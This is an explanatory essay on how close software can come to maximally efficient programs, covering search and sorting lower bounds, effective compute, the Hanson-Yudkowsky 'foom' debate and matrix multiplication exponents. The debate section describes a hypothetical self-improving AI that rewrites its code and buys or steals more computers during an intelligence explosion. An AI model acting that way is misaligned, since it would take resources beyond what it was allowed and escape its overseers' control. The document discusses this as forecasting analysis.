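# Upper bounds on algorithmic efficiency: how close software can come to the best possible program

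## What it means for a program to be as efficient as possible

Algorithmic efficiency is how much of a task a program gets done, at a stated quality, per unit of computing hardware. Two programs can take vastly different amounts of time to do the same job on the same machine, so a better program can have the same effect as a faster computer. These improvements have a limit, because for a task of a given size on a given computer, some program does the job with the least computation possible. An upper bound on algorithmic efficiency is a statement about where that limit lies.

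Mathematicians have proved how efficient a program can be for some well-defined tasks, such as searching a list. No such proof exists for recognising a face or training a chatbot, so estimates of the limit must rely on indirect evidence, such as the history of older algorithms, experiments on fixed hardware and comparisons with the human brain. Much of the recent interest comes from artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters who want to know how far AI could improve if the supply of computer chips stopped growing.

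### Two ways of counting

Computation, or "compute", here means the number of basic operations a program performs. In a search, these are comparisons between two items. In AI, they are floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training a model. Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers on example data until it performs well.

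Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation between compute and performance as $p = f_a(b)$, where $b$ is the compute budget, $p$ is the resulting performance, and the function $f_a$ is the algorithmic efficiency. Better software improves $f_a$. On a graph of performance against compute, this shifts the whole curve, so that the same compute gives higher performance and the same performance takes less compute.

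It is easier to compare how much computation programs need to reach the same performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later programs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs. By 2019, the best needed 44 times less than AlexNet. Gains in performance are harder to interpret because performance has no natural unit. Raising accuracy from 94.99% to 99.99% and raising it from 89% to 94% are both gains of five points, but the first removes all but about one in 500 errors, while the second removes fewer than half.

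Software can also improve by one of these counts without improving by the other. In Hernandez and Brown's tests, VGG-11, which came after AlexNet, needed more compute to reach any accuracy that both could reach, but it ended up more accurate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)* gives a hypothetical case of the opposite kind, in which the cost of scoring 50% on a test falls year after year while the best score anyone can get stays at 75%.

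So anyone estimating the room left for improvement has to specify whether they mean cutting compute or raising capability. In a footnote to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden suggest that there may be much less room for cutting compute. Nobody could train a human-level AI with the compute that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, uses for a single pass through its network, but there is no equally obvious limit to raising capability.

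Algorithmic efficiency should be kept separate from price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* distinguishes algorithmic efficiency, which is performance per FLOP, from hardware price performance, which is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Dollar figures combine the two. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to reach one standard level of accuracy in image recognition fell tenfold. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same level 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Cheaper chips, cheaper rental and fuller use of each chip also lower the dollar figure.

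### Searching a list of a million

A program can find a name in a sorted list of a million names by starting at the top and checking each one in turn, which takes about 500,000 comparisons on average. Binary search, which fits into a dozen lines of code, starts in the middle instead. If the target name comes before the middle name alphabetically, the program discards the second half of the list; otherwise it discards the first half. It then repeats this with the remaining names. Each comparison halves the list, so the search takes at most 20 comparisons, about 25,000 times fewer than the first method's average.

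Almost no further gain is possible, and the proof is short. OpenDSA's *Lower Bounds on Searching Lists*, a chapter of an online textbook, represents any search method as a tree. The first comparison is the root, and unless it finds the right name, it leads to one of two branches, "earlier" or "later", each with its own next comparison. A tree one comparison deep can locate one name, a tree two deep can locate three, and a tree $k$ deep can locate $2^k - 1$. Nineteen comparisons therefore cover 524,287 names, which is too few, while 20 cover 1,048,575. Every method that works by comparisons sometimes needs at least 20 of them, and binary search never needs more. Binary search also has the lowest average of any such method, at about 19 comparisons.

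Anyone who extrapolated from the 25,000-fold gain to predict the next one would have been completely wrong. After a large gain, the remaining possible gain may be large or zero.

The proof covers only programs that get all their information about the list by comparing names. If the entries are instead numbers spread evenly over their range, a program can estimate a number's position from its size, much as people open a telephone book near the back to look for Watson. This method, called interpolation search, takes a number of steps that grows with $\log\log n$ on average, where $n$ is the length of the list. That is four or five steps for a million entries, ignoring constant factors. On very unevenly spread data, it can be far slower than binary search. The limit of 20 still holds for the task as defined in the proof, because interpolation search uses an extra fact about the data and an extra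 kind of operation. Every limit on efficiency depends on what the task is, what the program may do and what information it starts with.

Whether a program is as efficient as possible also depends on which work is counted. Binary search needs a sorted list, and OpenDSA points out that sorting is worthwhile only if many searches follow. For a single search of an unsorted list, a different proof shows that no comparison method can guarantee an answer in fewer than $n$ comparisons. Checking each item in turn, which was worse than binary search by a factor of 25,000 on a sorted list, is therefore optimal in this case.

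The 25,000-fold gain also applies only to a list of one particular length. With a thousand names the gain is about 50-fold, and with a billion it is about 17 million-fold. Some improvements in AI also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* finds that some of the most important advances in training save more as the amount of computation grows, so the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the scale and on the older method used for comparison. A claim that software has become "a thousand times more efficient" is incomplete without both.

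### The theoretical and the practical ceiling

The optimal program for a task is the one that does it with the least computation possible, whether or not anyone can find it. Its efficiency on given hardware is the theoretical ceiling. Such a ceiling must exist even for intelligence. Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, point out that no software will ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert. The smallest machine that could do so lies somewhere between the calculator and today's data centres, but nobody knows where.

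The practical ceiling is the best efficiency that searchers with limited time, data, intelligence and computing power can reach. For binary search the two ceilings coincide, since the optimal program is short and a student can verify that it is optimal. This is lucky, because searchers can't try every possible program. Even at 1,000 bits, which is very short for a program, there are $2^{1000}$ different strings, a number with more than 300 digits. Searchers rely instead on theory, experience and small successive improvements, so in practice they won't find an optimal program that these methods don't lead to.

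How efficient a design can get in practice depends on the method used to search for it. Davidson and Houlden mention a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. An engineer would see the shorter route at once, but evolution, which proceeds by blind variation, has not produced it in millions of years. The theoretical ceiling for this task is the same for both, but the practical ceiling is lower for evolution.

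Much the same disagreement arises over human researchers. An analyst at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, thinks it is probably quite hard to find new methods that greatly improve AI without more training compute, since otherwise someone would have found them already. But the analyst acknowledges that a data centre full of artificial geniuses might find what today's researchers have missed. That would raise the practical limit on efficiency without changing the theoretical one, though it is very hard to know in advance by how much.

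Intelligence may not be enough, though. Epoch AI's analyst quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. If so, even a brilliant team cannot tell its good ideas from its bad ones without large computers, which lowers its practical ceiling.

### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Efficiency gains multiply, and the numbers soon become unwieldy, so researchers count them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and six are a factor of a million. Orders of magnitude add when the gains multiply. The switch from checking items one by one to binary search was a gain of about 4.4 orders of magnitude.

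Researchers also use multiplication to combine hardware and software gains in one measure. Effective compute is the computation used, multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. In an early example, the computation in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown estimated from measurements on photographs that software became 25 times more efficient over the same years. Effective compute therefore grew 7.5-million-fold, or nearly seven orders of magnitude, of which about 1.4 came from software.

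Hernandez and Brown describe a training run as having 7.5 million times more effective compute. Effective compute is the computation it would have taken to match the models of 2018 by scaling up those of 2012, with more computation, more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody ran the experiment, and Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work speculative. The factor of 25 comes from matching an old result in image recognition, while the largest runs of 2018 were doing other things, such as playing Go. They suspected that 25 was too low because it leaves out whatever software contributed to making a new ability possible.

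The measure works poorly for distillation, the practice of training a small model on a larger one's output. As Epoch AI's analyst notes, distillation can sharply cut the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. It does not let a developer with the largest budget reach a higher level of ability. Multiplying that budget by the savings from distillation would give a large figure for effective compute without any new ability.

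### Level, speed and locality

Discussions of how good software can become often run together three questions with separate answers.

The level of the ceiling is the efficiency of the best possible program for a task. If existing software is two orders of magnitude below that ceiling, it can become at most 100 times more efficient, no matter who works on it or how hard.

The distance between current software and the best possible program does not determine how fast software will improve. Software might have room to become twelve orders of magnitude more efficient, but if each order of magnitude took ten times as much research as the one before, the last few would take more research than any civilisation could do. Progress can also be very fast when the limit is near. Binary search, for example, brought the searching of sorted lists nearly to its limit in one step.

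Locality is whether one project could reach maximum efficiency ahead of the rest of the world. This depends largely on whether improvements stay secret. Binary search gives its inventor no lasting advantage, because everyone can copy it. But Pilz and colleagues argue that even if every developer gets the same improvement, those with the most compute still get the best models and keep their lead. The exception is a task where performance has a maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader in that field has almost no room to improve and the others catch up.

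The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky touched on all of these questions in their long debate about AI, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) has a section on locality. Evidence about one question is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A proof that an algorithm is optimal settles the question of its level but doesn't show how long people took to find it. A record of steady yearly gains measures speed, but it may look the same even a year before the gains stop.

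The maximum level of efficiency matters to AI forecasters because of a possible feedback loop, in which AI writes better AI software, which makes a better AI, which writes better software still. This loop could run faster than one that has to wait for hardware, because new chips need factories, while a better training method can go straight into the next training run. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) observes that progress can go to infinity in simple mathematical models of the loop. Real software would reach a limit, and the distance to that limit caps what better software alone could add. The same note says progress could slow long before then, because of diminishing returns or regulation. Davidson and Houlden put the distance to the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, counted from the first AI that can do all of AI research by itself,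 so their highest estimate is ten billion times their lowest.

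## What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far software can improve

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky thought such a jump likely and called it "foom". Hanson thought it unlikely but worth guarding against. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011.

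Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how many separate improvements it would take to make programs much better than existing ones, and about whether one team could find those improvements before everyone else. Neither based his argument on a low limit on how much software can improve.

### What both men accepted

In the live debate, Hanson granted that a box the size of a human brain could be "vastly more powerful" than a brain, and that a head like Yudkowsky's would become vastly more powerful if it held much more of the right material. The second point is close to a claim about algorithmic efficiency, because the hardware stays the same and only its contents change.

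An audience member asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world. Hanson had no doubt that it could. Yudkowsky then asked whether an object the size of his phone could, and Hanson answered "Probably." These answers are weaker evidence about software, because the object would also benefit from a thousand years of hardware improvements.

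Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between saying that much better minds were impossible or out of reach and saying that the whole world would reach them together. Yudkowsky wanted to ask whether the potential exists (the level of the ceiling) separately from whether one team could capture it (locality). Hanson later told the audience that the dispute was about how local the change would be when it started, and that the eventual rate of change was a separate question.

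Hanson denied that anyone could make minds billions of times smarter than people just by rearranging their architecture, meaning the overall structure of a mind or program. This leaves open other ways of reaching a very high level. Yudkowsky accepted in 2008 that physics limits what anyone can do on fixed hardware, but said he would still count his prediction as correct if those limits lay far above anything people now think of as normal.

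### Hanson's case: many modules and a mass of detail

By 2014, Hanson's argument against a sudden local jump had four main premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks, and it comes from having many good modules, the parts of a mind or program that each do a narrow job.
2. A system that innovates much better than others across many fields needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
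3. In a large system, architecture matters less than getting a great many details right.
4. Good ideas for software are usually available already, but have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them.

Hanson concluded that no small project could improve its software vastly faster than the rest of the world, which is already innovating as well as it can.

Hanson compared a mind to New York. Planners could design a new city with better roads and subways and build it in the desert, but he predicted that few people would move there, because a city is good mainly for the many people in it doing many specific things. He thought that minds likewise get most of their power from content, meaning their knowledge and learned routines. He had worked in AI for nine years, and said that older researchers kept seeing familiar architectures return under new names. He found similar examples in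 economic history, such as locomotives, which engineers made faster and more economical in many small steps.

Hanson's test case for runaway improvement was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Engelbart had many of the key insights decades early, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make someone 10% better at various problems, but that a mouse doesn't design better mice. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

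Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about IQ. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single general ability, which an engineer could improve all at once, would explain this pattern, but Hanson pointed out that separate modules could also produce it. Suppose a mind has 100 modules, whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses a random half of them. Any two tasks then share about 25 of their 50 modules, so people's scores on the two have a correlation of about 0.5, even though the model includes no general ability.

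*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. Several concern where progress comes from. Hanson writes that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses and that most economic progress does not come from basic research. One commenter complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than his flat assertions suggest, and Muehlhauser agreed.

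Most of this is about how fast software improves and whether a small team could do most of the improving. Suppose a program divides its running time equally among 1,000 modules. Making one module instantaneous saves only 0.1% of the time, but making every module 100 times faster makes the whole program 100 times faster. Having many modules slows the work and favours a large community over a small team, but it doesn't lower the theoretical ceiling. It could lower the practical ceiling if the last few hundred modules cost more to improve than anyone is willing to pay, but Hanson did not argue that they would.

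### Does better software wait for better hardware?

By contrast, the premise about hardware could mean that software has little room to improve if the hardware stays the same. Hanson took it up in 2013, after noticing that algorithms seemed to have improved at roughly the same rate as computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades. The similarity was surprising because huge companies develop hardware in closely coordinated programmes, while algorithms come mostly from small groups working on their own problems.

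Hanson considered several shared causes. Perhaps digital technologies are easier to reason about formally, or perhaps both fields benefit from better software tools. The explanation that best fit what he had heard was that better hardware leads to better algorithms. In this account, there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them on the computers they have. When computers improve, researchers can try more ideas, and some of these beat the previous best.

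He later added another way that better hardware could improve software. People may already know algorithms that are faster only on inputs too large for small machines. Suppose one algorithm takes $n^2$ steps to process $n$ items and another takes $1000\,n\log_2 n$. The second takes far fewer steps for very long lists, but more steps for lists shorter than about 14,000 items. Someone whose computer can handle only 5,000 items has no use for it. When that person gets a bigger computer and switches to the second algorithm, the change looks like progress in software, even though the algorithm was already known.

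These two explanations have different consequences for the ceiling. If researchers needed big computers only to find an algorithm, the finished algorithm may still run well on a small computer, which then had unused potential all along. If the algorithm helps only with large problems, the small computer never had that potential.

Hanson drew two predictions from the hypothesis:

- Gains in serial hardware, which carries out one step after another, had slowed by 2013, while gains in parallel hardware, which carries out many steps at once, had not. Parallel algorithms should therefore keep improving at the old rate, and serial algorithms should slow down.
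- When limits on power use eventually slow parallel hardware too, progress in algorithms should slow by a comparable amount.

Researchers can test the first of these against long records of how fast algorithms improved on standard problems. Hanson also inferred that self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains, since an AI that rewrites its own code does not get a bigger computer by doing so. This follows only if the AI would need as many experiments as human researchers do. If it were better at guessing which ideas will work, it could find more of them on the same hardware, and the historical link between hardware and algorithms would no longer hold.

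### Yudkowsky's case: a weak designer and a small step

Yudkowsky's belief in a high ceiling starts from how the human brain evolved. Evolution is simple and very slow, and in the live debate he described how to estimate its speed. If two parents have sixteen children and only two survive to reproduce, selection has picked one in eight, which is three bits of information, or three yes-or-no choices. He cited one estimate that puts the overall limit at around one bit per generation, though he mentioned another argument for a faster rate. At one bit per generation and 20 years per generation, the five million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated allow for about 250,000 bits, or roughly 30 kilobytes.

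The whole human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and Yudkowsky took at least 90% of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the entire body. He argued that the brain's design must therefore be fairly simple, simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. He guessed that researchers were about ten insights away from understanding intelligence, each as big as the best existing ones, and called this one of his more intuitive claims. But a short design can still be very hard to find. Even 75 megabytes is 600 million bits, and nobody could search all the programs of just 1,000 bits.

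Yudkowsky also thought that the brain works badly. His example was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of a few cards to turn over to check a simple rule. Most choose wrongly, despite having billions of neurons. In the passage Muehlhauser reproduces, Hanson replied that many human biases are useful adaptations to a complex social life, and that very smart AI will show many biases too. If he is right about the adaptations, some of these mistakes come from a brain doing a different job well, so they are poor evidence that a better design could do everything better.

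Yudkowsky gave more weight to the comparison with chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains but have almost exactly the same areas, and evolution had no time to add much complicated new machinery. Yet humans do science, and chimpanzees take almost no part in the economy. So a small change to the design had an enormous effect. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* adds that improvement did not become drastically harder along the way, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though Yudkowsky calls this statement "incredibly oversimplified". If brains had been close to the best possible design, we would expect the last steps to have been the slowest.

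Hanson accepted that something important had happened, but he thought humans beat other primates mainly because they could share culture. In his view, small differences between brains can have a large effect if they let a species start to pass on and accumulate what its members learn, but that gain happens only once. "How many more things are there like that?" he asked in the live debate, and Yudkowsky thought that one or two would be enough.

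Hanson's account makes the chimpanzee comparison much weaker as evidence about the ceiling. People today can do far more than people 50,000 years ago with much the same brains, so a large part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from accumulated knowledge. But this also shows that the same hardware can do far more with better content, which Hanson could use to argue for a high ceiling. He came close to making that argument when he predicted that people would eventually scan human brains, run them as computer models and remove the inefficiencies. He evidently thought the brain's software could be made more efficient.

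Yudkowsky's clearest statement about how far software can improve was a rough estimate in 2008 that a desktop computer from that year could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that perhaps even one from 1996 could.

### Reinvesting the gains

Software could have a lot of room to improve and still improve slowly. Yudkowsky's argument for fast improvement was about reinvestment. People used farming, science and computers to invent more things, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains or rewrite how their neurons work, whereas an AI could expand its own hardware and rewrite its own code. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on such reinvestment as the central question, and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

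In a reactor, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to is called $k$. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in steps, and after each step but the last, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. After the last step, $k$ was 1.0006 and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and that nobody understands minds as well as Fermi understood uranium.

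He describes three cases for AI, where $k$ is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

If $k$ is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many tasks in computer science need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work $w$ in improving itself then gets back only about $\log(w)$, and if it reinvests that gain, it gets $\log(w+\log(w))$. Starting from 100 units of work and using natural logarithms, the successive results are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so progress stops almost at once. People could still build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such AIs would get only slightly more done than one.

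With $k$ slightly above 1, the result is "combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky says this is roughly Hanson's view, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it.

If $k$ is well above 1, the result is an "explosion", which Yudkowsky expected. The AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more computers. When these immediate improvements run out, it is clever enough to design new molecular machinery and build much faster processors.

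Even in Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion, the easy software gains eventually run out. His argument didn't require software improvements alone to produce the whole explosion, because better software only had to make the AI good enough to obtain better hardware. The value of $k$ describes how much the next improvement helps, not where the ceiling is, and it would have to fall below 1 as a program approached the limit of its hardware.

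In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would nearly always either stop quickly or explode. Steady progress at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely. Some readers wanted equations with numbers in them, but his 2013 work doesn't supply those either. It presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Self-improvement that stops

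Yudkowsky gave two examples of programs that worked on themselves and got nowhere much. Both are in *Recursion, Magic*.

One is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. Programmers can make the compiler itself faster by running it on its own code. But it is only allowed to change how fast a program runs, not what the program does, so the faster compiler makes the same changes as before, and running it on itself again achieves nothing. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, compares this to buying a single bond rather than reinvesting the interest in more bonds so that the money grows exponentially.

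There is an exception. A compiler might search for improvements until it runs out of time, in which case a faster compiler would find more of them. Suppose that the first round makes it 20% faster, and that each later round adds a fifth of what the round before added. The total gain is then 20%, 24%, 24.8% and so on, and the series has a limit:

$$0.2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^3 + \dots = \frac{0.2}{1-0.2} = 0.25$$

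The compiler never gets more than 25% faster, because $k$ is 0.2. This limit has little to do with the theoretical ceiling, since a human programmer with a new idea might double the compiler's speed the next day.

The other example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat worked on in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could change heuristics, including themselves. It started with the rule "investigate extreme cases", for example, and moved on to "investigate cases close to extremes". Lenat used it to design computer chips and also fleets for a war game called Traveller, in which it became champion without having played a human before. Lenat helped by pruning its heuristics by hand, but each round of changes still led to fewer useful new ones, until he couldn't get EURISKO to improve any further.

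Yudkowsky and Hanson explained this failure differently. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities, so it made changes either blindly or by following simple rules. Hanson agreed with Lenat that EURISKO didn't know enough. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, to supply that knowledge. By the time of the live debate Cyc had not taken off either, which Yudkowsky took as weak evidence against Lenat's explanation. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough.

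EURISKO is weak evidence for either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's position. According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), nobody had reproduced Lenat's results after almost thirty years, and it was unclear how much of the success was due to Lenat himself. Neither explanation implies that EURISKO was near the best possible program. Like the compiler, it stopped because it was bad at finding the next improvement, so a self-improving program that stalls may still have enormous room for improvement.

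It is still unclear whether a more capable system would stall in the same way. Der Spiegel (2026) reported the AI company Anthropic as saying that nobody had yet achieved recursive self-improvement, but that systems capable of it "could arrive before most institutions are prepared".

### The argument from Go

In 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Its design was simpler than earlier versions, and it reached a superhuman level after three days and became the strongest version so far. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence for his side. People had developed their knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind got better results without using any of it. A single laboratory had done this without buying components from a wider industry. In only two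 years, Go programs had gone from no threat to professionals to far better than any of them, without any self-improving AI.

Hanson replied that he had never denied that simple tools could be superhuman at narrow tasks. Computers have long been able to sort lists and fit lines to data better than people can. AlphaGo Zero added one more such tool, but he doubted that it was close to the last one needed for a system that could do most jobs in the economy. He expected such a system to still be a complicated combination of many tools. Evidence about the complexity of broad systems would change his mind, but one narrow program could provide very little of it.

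Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play unlimited games against itself, but facts about the outside world may take longer to gather. He asked anyone who relied on this difference to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it.

The Go result is more relevant to the ceiling than to the rest of the debate. Generations of talented people had devoted their lives to a single well-defined task and were still well short of what was possible. This is a reason not to treat the best human performance as a sign of where the limit is. But the result doesn't measure algorithmic efficiency, because AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips and nobody compared its computation with that of a human player's brain.

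Large language models later provided some evidence for each man's view. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models from 2019 and 2020, which beat many specialised programs with a very simple design. That supports Yudkowsky on architecture. But the models also used "tons of compute", in Kokotajlo's words, and learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of content Hanson thought an AI would need.

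### How later readers scored the predictions

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes through the debate book for predictions that could be checked against the following fifteen years. For each prediction, the reviewer asks whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

| Disputed question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
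| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer models of scanned brains? | AI | Scanned brains, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help other projects? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Algorithms | Hardware and content | Hanson |
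| Can a good architecture do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, and that weighting the questions differently would give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

Several commenters disagreed, especially about sharing. One pointed out that developers mostly train each new language model from scratch, and that two models can't simply swap what they know. Another replied that developers can average two models' internal numbers if the models had the same early training, and that they often train one model on another's output. The reviewer and the commenters were partly talking about different kinds of sharing. Human engineers copy designs from one another all the time, as Hanson expected, but they can't easily move a particular skill from one finished model into another.

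Of these disputes, only the one about algorithms and hardware has much to do with how far software can improve. The reviewer argued that AlexNet, the photograph-labelling program of 2012, used mostly old ideas, and that its main novelty was running a much larger network on graphics processors. By 2020, the computation in large training runs had grown more than 10,000-fold, far more than the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Hernandez and Brown measured. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky thought that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, than with a shipment of modern chips. Nobody can test this, but people can reach different conclusions about the same history depending on whether they look at chips or ideas.

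*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's response that recent results had needed huge amounts of computation because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", not because of a basic fact about computer science. The reviewer replied that, whatever Yudkowsky thinks now, anyone who had believed him during the debate would have been extremely surprised by how much computation AI used in the 2010s. Both points can be true, because Yudkowsky was making a claim about the theoretical ceiling, and the record of the 2010s is about what human researchers managed to find. Their failure to fit a human-level mind onto a 2008 desktop makes it less likely that such a program is easy to discover. Showing that no such program exists would require a proof that every possible program for the job needs more computation than the desktop can supply.

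## What mathematics proves about the best possible program

A lower bound is a proof that every program for a task needs at least a certain amount of computation. This limits how efficient any program for the task can be, so where someone has proved a good lower bound, we know how much room for improvement is left.

### Sorting is close to its limit

A simple way to sort 1,000 items is to compare every item with every other, which takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort, a standard method, cuts the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing the first item left in each and taking the smaller. It needs at most 8,977 comparisons.

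The proof that little more is possible resembles the one for searching. A list of $n$ items can arrive in $n!$ different orders, where $n!$ stands for $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$, and a program has to rearrange each of them differently. Each comparison has two possible results, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ orders. It follows that

$$2^k \ge n!, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \ge \log_2(n!) \approx n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n.$$

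Three items, for example, have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish only four, so sorting them requires three. For 1,000 items, the base-2 logarithm of the number of orders is slightly more than 8,529, so every method sometimes needs at least 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort needs about 5% more than that in the worst case, so no method can save more than a few percent over it. Even that full saving may not be possible. For 12 items the formula gives 29 comparisons, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s showed that 30 are necessary.

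Like the limit on searching, this bound applies only to programs that compare items. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that people mostly want to sort numbers or text, which programs can do without comparisons. Radix sort, for instance, puts each number into one of ten bins by its last digit, gathers the bins, and repeats with the next digit. A thousand three-digit numbers take three passes, or about 3,000 steps. Timsort does compare items, but it saves work on the many real lists that are already partly in order.

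### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication matters more for AI because neural networks spend most of their computation on it. A matrix is a grid of numbers. Each entry in the product of two $n \times n$ matrices combines a row of one with a column of the other, which takes $n$ multiplications. There are $n^2$ entries, so the textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications.

In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). The saving compounds for larger matrices, because a program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat the blocks as the entries of a two-by-two matrix, and then cut each block again. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of cutting reduce the number of multiplications from $8^{10}$ (1.07 billion)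 to $7^{10}$ (282 million). In general, the work for matrices with $n$ rows grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$.

Mathematicians then tried to lower the exponent further. It can't be below 2, since a program has to write down $n^2$ entries. By the end of the 1980s they had brought it down to about 2.3755. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 had been small and extremely difficult to obtain. Alman and Li (2026) give 2.371339 as the record before the AI results of that autumn. That record took more than 35 years of further work and, at $n$ = one million, saves about 6% compared with the 1980s exponent.

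A stall like this could mean that mathematicians were near the limit or that they had run out of ideas. Many specialists thought the true exponent was 2. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recalls that he often heard colleagues say so with extreme confidence, and that he doubted them only because neither side had a strong argument.

In early October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that matrix multiplication can achieve an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians soon proved the same result by their own methods, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) added an explicit algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

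Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the lower bound's proof by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, mathematicians could use it to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether all the items in a list are different, as many times as they liked. Enough rounds would take the network below the minimum size set by a separate proof, so no such method exists. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an independent rebuild that passed two separate checkers.

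At $n$ = one million, ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 cuts the work about 5-fold. An exponent of 2 would have cut it a further 32-fold, but that is now known to be impossible. So the limit was farther off than the long stall suggested, but much closer than the experts had guessed.

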